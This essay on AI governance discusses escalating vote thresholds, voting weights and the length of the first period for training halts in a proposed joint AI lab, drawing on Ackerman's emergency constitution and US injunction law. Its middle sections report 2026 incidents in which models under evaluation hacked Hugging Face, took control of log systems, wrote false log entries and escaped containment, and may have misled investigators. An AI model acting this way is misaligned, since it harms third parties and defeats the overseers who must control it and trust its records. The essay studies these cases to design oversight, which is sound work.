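In the Dutch example, an extension needs votes from six of the nine founders whether the halt has lasted one month or eight. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, has proposed requiring more votes for each extension than for the last. He designed this rule for the months after a terrorist attack, when a government may want to detain people on evidence too weak for an ordinary arrest.

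### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, assumes that an established democracy would survive even a very large attack. What worries him is that politicians would use the panic to restrict freedom permanently. He would therefore give governments strong powers at once and make them steadily harder to keep:

1. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not.
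2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months need 60% of the votes.
4. The two months after that need 70%.
5. Every later extension needs 80%.

If a vote fails, or nobody holds one, the emergency lapses. Ackerman calls the rising requirement a "supermajoritarian escalator", and it reaches 80% between the sixth and the eighth month. A government could not reset the requirement to a simple majority by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another. The new emergency would need the share the old one had reached, and that share would fall one step every two months until a simple majority was enough again. In a joint lab, such a rule would make Germany's second halt harder to confirm, but Germany would still get its 30 days.

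Ackerman gives several reasons for requiring a larger majority for each extension. Six months in detention damages a person's life far more than a week does, so a later extension needs a better justification. Repeated approval by the same narrow majority would also make the emergency look normal. Israel's basic law limits an emergency to one year but lets parliament renew it indefinitely by simple majority. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been in a state of emergency since its creation. He thinks modern societies are too divided to keep producing 80% majorities unless the attacks continue.

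He also expects the escalator to change how politicians behave. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use emergency powers with restraint. Legislators who have doubts but fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at the start, when it would pass without them, then say a few months later that they have supported it twice and that this is enough. To check whether Congress had enough potential dissenters, Ackerman looked at how the American Civil Liberties Union scored members of the House of Representatives on 15 issues. He found that 115 members, more than a quarter of the House, had sided with the group on 80% of them. That would be enough to block an extension requiring an 80% vote.

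Ackerman prefers an "escalator", in which each extension needs a larger majority, to a fixed limit on an emergency's length. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, for 60 days. It must then end even if the danger continues, which Ackerman thinks would tempt officials to break the law. In South Africa, the threshold rises only once. A simple majority of parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months, but each further extension of up to three months needs 60%. In the 1999 election, the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes. The founders of a joint lab should compare any threshold with the largest member's share of the votes before they adopt it.

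### The Roman dictatorship

Ackerman took his inspiration from the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist the proposal unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He also depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome had about ninety dictators over three hundred years. By Ackerman's account, none of them broke the six-month limit or appointed another dictator when his term ended.

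Ackerman does not recommend copying this. Modern countries choose experienced politicians as leaders, and he thinks it would be odd to replace those leaders when the situation is worst. Rome's record may also owe a lot to its political class, in which consuls changed every year and aristocrats took turns in office.

The ban on self-appointment is still useful for a joint lab, because it separates the person who declares an emergency from the person who gains power from it. A charter could similarly bar the member that triggered a halt from voting to confirm it. The ban on renewal is less suitable, because it has the same fault as the Polish limit.

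### Who should see the evidence before each vote

A rising threshold gives the executive a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, because it can no longer rely on its own party. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would also nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would pick one. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the whole legislature before each vote on an extension, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, a legislative inquest, also led by the opposition, would have a year to publish its findings.

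In a presidential system, Ackerman would give the oversight role to the party that does not hold the presidency, even if that party controls Congress, because he wants overseers who do not belong to the side that already has the information.

In a joint lab, the engineers and the company that employs them have most of the information, and they usually want the halt to end, whereas Ackerman's executive wants the emergency to continue. The same principle would therefore give control of the oversight committee to members with no stake in that company. The Netherlands could nominate three people to chair it, and the founders who opposed the halt could choose among them. This would stop the Netherlands from installing a chair who was certain to agree with it.

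### Would repeated votes cool people down?

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, two other constitutional lawyers, Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004), doubt that Ackerman's emergencies would be short or rare. They object that "hundreds of days is not a short time". If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. They also expect politicians to find it hard not to declare an emergency once they have the option. After an attack that killed a dozen people, few would want to tell the victims' families that it had not been serious enough to count as an emergency. And after several false alarms, the public might come to see declarations as empty exercises.

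Tribe and Gudridge also worry that the escalator could help to prolong an emergency. They draw on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that people often suppress their doubts when most of those around them seem to agree, and that like-minded groups tend to move towards more extreme positions. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may strengthen these effects, so undecided legislators could join a growing majority. Tribe and Gudridge accept that nobody can know in advance whether this would happen.

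Ackerman replies in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that Sunstein's evidence comes from juries, whose members are new to making decisions together. He argues that politicians are much harder to sweep along because they hear competing arguments every day. If supermajority rules really had this effect, he adds, his critics should also want to reconsider the two-thirds vote for overriding a president's veto. He doesn't expect emergencies to become routine, because people whom the police had wrongly detained would be angry, once released, at the legislators who had voted for the emergency.

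Ackerman's best argument is for the automatic lapse. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but Congress has ignored this duty and the emergencies have continued. Under his proposal, a president who wanted to keep the powers would have to demand a vote. He predicts that most emergencies would end within six to eight months. But he concedes that a majority might repeal the whole scheme in a panic or pass other laws that bypass the escalator.

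A joint lab's nine founders are closer in number to a jury than a legislature, but their delegates would mostly vote on instructions from their governments, so pressure between governments should matter more than pressure inside the room. The objection about false alarms is more serious for a joint lab than for Congress because any founder could call a halt without persuading anyone.

### Does a rising threshold suit a training halt?

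Ackerman's escalator protects people from a government that wants to keep its emergency powers. A training halt detains nobody and is meant to prevent an accident, so several of his reasons for the escalator are weaker here.

A long halt does become more expensive in one way, because the run that members have already paid for loses value. By Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress, a new run started after six months could match the old one with about 42% less computing, so most of what the members have paid for may soon be obsolete. Members should eventually have to decide openly whether to cancel the run, and a rising threshold would push them to make that decision.

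The danger, however, may not fade with time. After a terrorist attack, the security services gradually learn who was responsible and the public calms down, while a halted model stays as it was when the operators saved the checkpoint. Only an investigation can show that the model is safer than the triggering member feared, and it may confirm the danger. In that case, a rising vote threshold would make the halt harder to keep just as the reasons for it became stronger.

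Ackerman also requires an actual attack before anyone can declare an emergency. He rejects a rule based on warnings because a government could invent or exaggerate them. He has in mind Indira Gandhi, who declared an emergency in India in the 1970s after a court found her guilty of electoral offences. A halt is most useful before an accident, so a joint lab cannot wait for one and has to accept more false alarms than Ackerman would. This is a reason to make halts based on unproven alarms harder to extend.

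Who should be able to block an extension also depends on what cannot be undone. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) model a group that can carry out an irreversible project now or postpone the decision to a second period, when the voters will know more about whether they want it. They find that the best rule requires a supermajority. This fits the intuition that a narrow vote should not be enough to give up the chance to learn more.

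If restarting a training run is the irreversible step, their result supports a high threshold for restarting. An escalator instead makes the halt harder to extend. But members can usually stop a restarted run again if something new alarms them. Restarting is irreversible only if the next stretch of training could cause irreparable harm, for example if the model might escape the lab's control. A very long halt can also be irreversible, because it may leave nothing worth resuming.

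Messner and Polborn also find that a higher threshold can make some voters more willing to act at once. A project can even pass in the first period under a supermajority rule when a simple majority would have postponed it, possibly because voters who expect to lose under a high threshold later have less to gain by waiting. In a joint lab, members who expected a later extension to fail might try to cancel the run early, while they still had the votes. The model doesn't show which percentages a lab should choose, and its voters learn about their own preferences, whereas a lab's members would mostly be learning about a danger they share.

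Raising the threshold with each extension therefore makes sense only while the danger remains unproven. The charter could raise it each time investigators finish the planned tests and find nothing, and leave it unchanged if someone has withheld logs or delayed the work. If independent investigators confirm the danger, the reversed default should replace the rising threshold.

### Counting votes by equity

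The choice between 60% and 70% matters less than who holds the votes. In MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, states in good standing share 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale. The first case assumes that all of this equity carries votes, that every holder votes, and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 2% each.

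The United States can then decide any simple-majority vote alone. It can also block any vote that requires a higher threshold, because all the other shareholders together have only 48%. A halt that the United States opposes therefore always lapses at its first confirming vote. The Netherlands could not extend such a halt beyond the first period even if it convinced every government in the project except the United States.

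A halt that the United States supports would go through Ackerman's steps as follows:

| Threshold | What the United States needs besides its own 52% |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Nothing |
| 60% | Five of the eight other founders |
| Two thirds | All eight other founders |
| 70% | All eight, plus 3 points from other shareholders |
| 80% | All eight, plus 13 points from other shareholders |

Other shareholders could also replace some of the founders in these coalitions. All nine founders together have 67%, which is enough for a 60% threshold and barely enough for two thirds, but not enough for 70%. Under Ackerman's steps, all nine governments could agree that a model was dangerous and still lose the third confirming vote, because states or companies that had bought a stake wanted training to resume.

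The United States could easily get around this, and it is the only country that could do so alone. MacAskill does not list halting a run among the major decisions, so the United States could let the emergency halt lapse and then use a simple majority vote to order the lab to stay stopped. Ackerman feared that Congress would get around his escalator with ordinary laws in much the same way. It would do less harm here, because a long halt ought to lead to an open decision to stop the run.

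MacAskill's plan also denies votes to companies, which changes the voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23%, only the other 77% would carry votes. The states in good standing might not vote either, because the board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment. The table shows the result in each case.

| Voters | All equity votes | Companies hold 23% and cannot vote | Only the nine founders vote |
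|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| All nine founders | 67% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 32.5% | 22.4% |

Selling equity to companies would thus increase American power, although no company could vote. Once companies held about 13.3 points, the United States would have 60% of the votes, and at 22 points it would have two thirds. Only the separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree would then limit it on major decisions. If only the founders voted, the United States could extend any halt by itself even with a 70% threshold. With an 80% threshold, it would need the support of one other founder.

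### Counting votes by state

If each founder has one vote, the United States loses its veto. The table shows how many founders must support an extension, first with all nine voting and then without the triggering member.

| Threshold | All nine founders vote | Triggering member does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| 60% | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Two thirds | 6 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
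| 70% | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| 80% | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 |

Even at 80%, no single government can end a halt, but any two can. Ackerman's percentages work much better with equal votes than with weighted ones, since each step requires exactly one more founder's vote. But equal votes would give the founder with more than half of the investment the same say as one with less than 2%, and the United States would probably refuse to accept that for an open-ended halt.

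### Leaving out the triggering member

Everyone knows how the triggering member will vote, so its vote gives the others no evidence about whether the alarm is justified. Excluding it would leave confirmation to governments that had not already committed themselves. But the triggering member may understand the evidence best, and excluding it could discourage governments from calling halts.

When votes are counted by state, whether the Netherlands votes makes little difference. Either way, it needs five other founders at 60%, six at 70% and seven at 80%. Excluding it raises the requirement by one founder only at a simple majority and at two thirds.

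Excluding the Netherlands could matter more if the charter counted only votes cast. On day 26, five founders voted for the extension and two against, which is 71% in favor and would pass a 70% threshold. Without the Dutch vote, the result would be four to two, which is exactly two thirds and would fail.

With votes weighted by equity, excluding the Netherlands would raise the American share only from 52% to 53%. Excluding the United States from votes on its own halts would matter much more, because it could otherwise call a halt and confirm it alone by simple majority, as a government does with its own safeguard tariff. If the United States could not vote, the eight other founders would have 31% of the remaining votes, and whoever had bought the 23% would have 48%. If companies held all of that 23% and were also excluded, the eight founders would have exactly 60%.

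However, the United States could ask an ally to send the notice and then vote on the extension with its full 52%. The charter could bar any member that helped prepare the notice from voting, but such help would be very hard to prove. Counting votes by state is a better protection, because an ally's help would then gain the United States only one vote.

As a compromise, the first extension could require only a majority of states, while later ones could also require a majority of votes weighted by equity. Five of the eight founders other than the triggering member could then extend a halt by 30 days over American objections, but any further extension would need American consent. At its 52% share, the extra 30 days would cost the United States about $115 million. It might accept that limited cost in return for control over longer halts. If it insisted on weighted votes from the start, the smaller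 founders would do better to bargain for a longer first period than for a different percentage.

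## How long does it take to investigate an alarm about an AI system?

In the few documented cases from 2026, AI developers and testers took about a week to establish the basic facts of an alarm. In the one case with a full record, outside reviewers took about a month to publish their findings. Companies took between 11 days and nearly six weeks to restart the work they had stopped. A longer first period would help a member that halts a training run only if investigators can learn enough in the extra days to persuade the other members.

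Four durations matter for a halt:

- **Noticing** is the time between an event and the moment when somebody with authority recognises it as a problem.
- **Establishing the basic facts** means finding out what happened, which models were involved and whether the danger continues.
- **Independent review** is the time that people outside the developer need to check its account.
- **Fixing the cause** lasts until the developer can restart with reasonable confidence that the same thing won't happen again.

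OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats detection separately but puts investigation and mitigation under one heading. That suits a company that does both itself. A joint lab has to separate investigation from mitigation, because its members may have to vote after the investigators report and before the engineers fix anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates up to the attribution come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

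| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised activity by models in training |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
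| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 29 July | Outside reviewers arrive at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest training run it had held back |

The reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, and the largest run restarted two days later. In the meantime, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that this pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, according to Fortune's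 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The delay to the largest run is an imperfect measure of how long the repairs took, because OpenAI also wanted more evidence from smaller runs before going ahead. It had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules.

### Noticing can take longer than the investigation

OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. According to the writer Dubach, Hugging Face had cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, so it stopped the attack six days before OpenAI, the company responsible, noticed anything.

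The delay is longer if counted from the first observations in May, about eight weeks before 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The company accepts that some could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not know what another team had seen in May.

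Other cases took months to become public. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Months also passed between an incident involving a Medicare portal and its disclosure. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its models (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Some of the time before a disclosure may have been spent deciding what to publish, so these gaps are upper limits on how long it took to notice the incidents.

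Better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. OpenAI says a monitoring model detected a containment failure on 20 September, and the company appears to have begun pausing training the same day.

In a joint lab, the time it takes to notice a problem falls before day 0 and uses up none of the first period. A long delay still affects the halt, because investigators have far more to examine when a problem has gone unnoticed for two months. The decision of 27 June is also a reason to give several members access to the alerts, since a Dutch evaluator who read the same alert might have judged it differently from the on-call staff. But a right to halt training would not have been enough, because OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time. The power to halt a run would also have to cover risky tests of the resulting model.

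### The basic facts take about a week

OpenAI took only a day to link the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face. It was lucky that Hugging Face had already been investigating for days and could match OpenAI's findings against its own records.

The first public account was incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it said that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the models had also used accounts on four other services. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the prototype. The main facts were fairly stable about ten days after the alert, but the count of roughly 1,200 models communicating with one another did not appear until the August reports.

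Two other cases took about as long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran cyber evaluations from 25 to 28 July and reported on them about a week later. OpenAI confirms that AISI considered some actions by OpenAI's model unsanctioned. OpenAI published an incident report within a week of the September failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the events of 20 September.

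These were all security incidents, in which computer logs record much of what happened and an outside victim may have its own logs. The Dutch dispute is about why the model tried to copy files, which is harder to settle because investigators have to run new tests. A week may be too short for that.

### Outside reviewers needed four weeks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for an investigation planned to last two days. It took six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report came out ten days after the last visit.

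The reviewers had to return mainly because the first data were incomplete. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 records of individual model runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 records, selected by a broader search, and the reviewers revised their report substantially. Twelve of the 28 days between their arrival and publication fell between visits, so a team with all the data from the start might have finished in two or three weeks.

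Even then, the review would not have covered every question the members of a joint lab might ask. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects that the agreement with OpenAI excluded, including whether the company's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated and what it planned to fix. The reviewers also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had proposed inquiries into that question in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

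The companies restarted without waiting for outsiders. OpenAI's two-week pause ended before the review appeared. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed them by 31 August, when it published a post on its security work. METR was still investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

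### Fixing the cause has no natural end

OpenAI's fastest repair failed. The company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations two days after the alert of 5 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Its engineers had repaired the system before anyone with authority understood what the models had been doing. This is a good reason not to end a halt on the strength of a quick fix while the basic facts are still unknown.

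Later repairs took longer. Anthropic's evaluations were suspended for up to 39 days, and OpenAI restarted its largest run 39 days after its discovery of 20 July. The September failure led to a second pause 23 days after that restart.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and set no date. During the pause, it had teams of AI models attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not hear of the restart until 23 October.

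By December the pause was over. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI was citing it as a costly choice made without knowing whether competitors applied similar standards. OpenAI kept working on the underlying problem after the restart. TechSpot had reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. In November the company introduced a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

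Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. A lab with that many weaknesses to find can always justify more time, so the members of a joint lab would have to decide what standard of repair is good enough.

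### Why a joint lab might be slower

These cases come mostly from two companies, which chose what to investigate and when to publish. OpenAI, METR and Redwood released their reports on the same day, so they may have been waiting for one another during some of the 37 days.

Each company also called its own halt. Its managers could order staff to cooperate, decide when the repairs were good enough and restart without asking anyone. No state has yet halted a training run against the wishes of others. In the Dutch example, the engineers who hold the logs want the run to continue, and governments on both sides would dispute the findings. The company cases are therefore better evidence of how fast an inquiry can go when people cooperate than of how long a contested one would take.

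On the other hand, companies had to negotiate access for outsiders after the event, and a joint lab could settle it beforehand.

### What the members need before they vote

Before they vote on whether to confirm the halt, members should at least know whether the logs are genuine, whether the behaviour occurs again under better test conditions, and whether resuming the run could make it worse or harder to detect. They also need an outside check of the answers.

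That check can be preliminary. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a first report before their second visit on 5 August, at most 16 days after OpenAI had linked its models to the attack. The report was based on incomplete data, and they later revised it substantially, but a similar report would be enough to decide whether to give the inquiry more time. Reversing the default would probably require something closer to the full review.

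Members can vote on whether to extend the halt before the repair is finished. If the danger is real, the unfinished repair is the reason to extend it. Members also don't need a full explanation of how training produced the behaviour, which may take months to work out. The first period therefore has to be long enough to establish the basic facts and complete a preliminary outside check, and the remaining work can continue during extensions.

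### Preserving the evidence and giving investigators access

Nine days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the reviewers' arrival. A joint lab could avoid most of that delay by appointing investigators, clearing them for secret material and agreeing on their terms before the first run begins.

The lab should copy its logs as soon as a halt begins, before engineers repair or rebuild anything. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the affected system's storage before rebuilding it. But the main record that Wijk and colleagues studied was a copy made on 20 July, after the models had gained control of the system that held it. They thought it unlikely that anything important had changed, but could not rule it out. About 7% of the model records also contained false entries. A continuous copy in a place that neither the models nor the lab's engineers can alter would remove most of this doubt. Keeping that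 copy in another member's territory would stop a host state from withholding it.

The records also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct them. Logging those times from the start would be much easier.

Investigators also need a working copy of the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype, which was sensible after an attack, but reviewers then could not test it. A joint lab could keep the halted checkpoint in a sealed facility where investigators can run it without connecting to outside networks. Because the July attack started during an evaluation, the lab should check the facility before testing begins.

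Computing power for the analysis is cheap compared with leaving a cluster idle. The reviewers used about $400,000 of AI services to read the records, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). An idle cluster in the Dutch example would cost that much in about 80 minutes. OpenAI raised the reviewers' limit on processing text tenfold between the first visit and the last, and a joint lab could grant the higher limit on day 1.

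However, the AI systems doing this work made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. The reviewers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A joint lab should use models from another developer where it can, and give people enough time to check the findings that could change votes.

Finally, the investigators need rights that the lab cannot narrow during a dispute. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, although the reviewers said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when the company named four outside assessors in November, it kept the power in many cases to approve team members and choose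 which staff they could interview. METR had asked in October for employee-level access to code and infrastructure. The founders of a joint lab would own the code and infrastructure, so they could write a charter that gives investigators this access and the right to report confidentially to every member without the lab's approval.

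## How long should a halt run before the confirming vote?

Existing rules let an emergency measure run for one week to 200 days before somebody has to confirm it, depending mostly on what has to happen in the meantime.

| Rule | Days before confirmation | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's emergency constitution | 7, or 14 if the legislature is not sitting | The legislature meets and votes |
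| US temporary restraining order | 14, plus up to 14 more for good cause | A judge hears both sides |
| Spanish decree-law | 30 | One chamber votes yes or no |
| Italian decree-law | 60 | Two chambers examine, amend and pass a law |
| War Powers Resolution | 60 | Congress authorises the operation |
| WTO provisional safeguard | 200 | National authorities investigate |

A parliament can meet within days but needs weeks to pass a law. The WTO's 200-day period is the only one in the table meant to allow time for an investigation, which is probably why it is so long. A training halt also has to allow time for an investigation, but the inquiries of 2026 established the basic facts in about a week and produced a first outside report within 16 days. A joint lab should therefore need far less than 200 days, even if its inquiries are slower.

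### Fourteen days under Rule 65(b)

A temporary restraining order resembles a halt that one member calls alone, because a US federal court can issue it after hearing only one side. Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (United States Code, 2010), the applicant must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the court could hear the other side. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the other side and explain why the court should not wait. The order expires after 14 days at most. The court can extend it by the same length for good cause, and by more only if the other side agrees.

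The rule also pushes the court to act well before the 14 days are up. The judge must hear the request for a longer order, called a preliminary injunction, at the earliest possible time and ahead of almost all other business. An applicant who does not pursue the request at that hearing loses the order. The other side can, after giving two days' notice, ask the court to lift the order. The applicant must normally provide security in case the order turns out to have wronged somebody, though the US government is exempt.

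Congress first imposed such limits in 1914, to deal with what a House report called "ill-considered injunctions without notice". *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1974, concerned a temporary order that employers had obtained from a California court in May 1970, during a dispute with a union. The case moved to a federal court, which refused the union's request to lift the order. When the union went back on strike in November, the employers argued that this refusal had made the order indefinite. The Supreme Court held that the order had expired on 30 May, and wrote that such orders should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer".

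The judges reasoned that the union's failed request could not prolong the order, because the employers had not yet had to prove their case. Similarly, a failed attempt to end a joint lab's halt early should not count as a confirming vote. The union's lawyer had received notice by telephone and argued in the California court the same day, but the Supreme Court did not accept this as a substitute for a hearing with time to prepare. A charter should also prevent the triggering member from getting a halt confirmed on day 1, before anybody has tested the model.

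The 14-day limit is partly a convention. The federal limit was 10 days until 2009, and North Dakota courts allow 28 days for the same kind of order. After the hearing, a North Dakota judge can extend the order by up to 14 days to reach a decision. A similar provision could have helped with India's steel duty, which expired before the finance ministry had decided.

A judge at such a hearing mostly weighs evidence the parties already have. The members of a joint lab would be waiting for tests that nobody had run yet, which is a reason to allow more than 14 days if the delay is not too expensive.

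### What a week of delay costs

The $7.4 million a day used so far in the Dutch example covers only the hardware of a $10.8 billion cluster. Epoch AI has modelled the full cost of a larger site, a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Chips, buildings, electricity, staff, taxes and the cost of capital come to about $8.5 billion a year, or $163 million a week. The estimate depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. A seven-year life would give about $134 million a week and a three-year life about $249 million.

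Sites of this size already exist. The largest in November 2026, run by Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Switching the machines off would save little. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use, electricity accounts for roughly $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest is the cost of equipment the owners have already bought.

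The lab could recover more by giving the chips other work. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip and 120% for its B200 chip between January and October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its B200 price at $8.50 an hour from 1 October. At that price, 100,000 chips would earn about $143 million a week.

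A joint lab could not expect nearly so much rent, because it would be offering a huge number of chips at once, for a few weeks, from a site that had just had a safety alarm. It could more easily use the chips for its own work. When rents are high, idle chips also cost their owners more than the purchase price suggests.

The lead lost during a halt is harder to estimate. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The next table rounds this doubling time to four months and shows how far a competitor who kept working could get during a halt.

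| Length of halt | Cost of one idle gigawatt | Doublings | Growth in a competitor's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $0.33 billion | 0.1 | 8% |
| 30 days | $0.70 billion | 0.25 | 19% |
| 60 days | $1.4 billion | 0.5 | 41% |
| 200 days | $4.7 billion | 1.6 | about threefold |

A lab that began four months ahead of its nearest competitor would still have half its lead after 60 days, but would be more than two months behind after 200 days.

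The growth figures are rough. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, which would make 60 days only about a third of a doubling. A halt also stops one run, not all of the lab's research, so its engineers might make up some of the time afterwards. But the delay can spread beyond the halted run. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, the stricter security standards it was adopting caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security. Competitors did not necessarily wait. PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

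### If nobody else is training

A lab could lose its lead during a halt only if somebody else kept training. Under MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries that continued it would lose access to AI-related trade. If everybody complied, a 60-day halt would delay the new model's benefits and leave expensive chips idle, but no competitor would gain on the project.

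But the cost of a halt might rise. MacAskill wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. A site three times the size of the one Epoch AI modelled would cost about $490 million per idle week.

The advantage also depends on countries outside the project. China would not be a founder, though the plan encourages it to join. A country that cared more about frontier AI than about trade could keep training, and would gain more the longer the halt lasted. Members could therefore accept a longer first period if they were confident that nobody outside was training.

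### A simple model of the best length

Suppose each week of a halt causes a loss of c. The halt ends when the inquiry finishes or after L weeks, whichever comes first. The inquiry would need T weeks, and F(L) is the probability that it finishes by week L. The alarm is correct with probability p, and if it is correct, resuming the run would cause harm H.

If the inquiry finishes in time, the members learn whether the alarm was right and avoid the harm. Otherwise the halt lapses and they take the risk. The best first period is the L that minimises

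c · E[min(T, L)] + pH · (1 − F(L))

E[min(T, L)] is the halt's average length in weeks, so multiplying it by c gives the expected cost of waiting. pH is the expected harm from resuming without an answer, and 1 − F(L) is the chance of having to do so.

Adding a week to the limit costs c if the inquiry is still running. The extra week is worth it if an unfinished inquiry has more than roughly a c/(pH) chance of finishing in that week. If pH is ten times c, that chance has to be above 10%.

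Now suppose that the inquiry is equally likely to finish in any week, however long it has already run. If one more week is worthwhile at the start, it will be just as worthwhile after a year, so the halt should never lapse. If it is not worthwhile at the start, it never will be, and there should be no halt. With a constant rate of finishing, λ, the total becomes

c/λ + (pH − c/λ) · e^(−λL)

As L grows, this total keeps falling when pH is larger than c/λ and keeps rising when pH is smaller, so neither case gives a finite best length. For example, a rate of 0.2 a week makes c/λ equal to 5c. If pH is 10c, the total falls from 10c towards 5c without reaching it. If pH is 4c, it rises from 4c towards 5c.

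In this model, members can justify an end date only if the inquiry's prospects worsen over time. They often do, since investigators tend to settle the easy questions early. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's August 2026 rules require teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. Teams can probably rule out many false alerts in that time. The harder alerts would take weeks to investigate, and some might never get a clear answer.

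### A worked case

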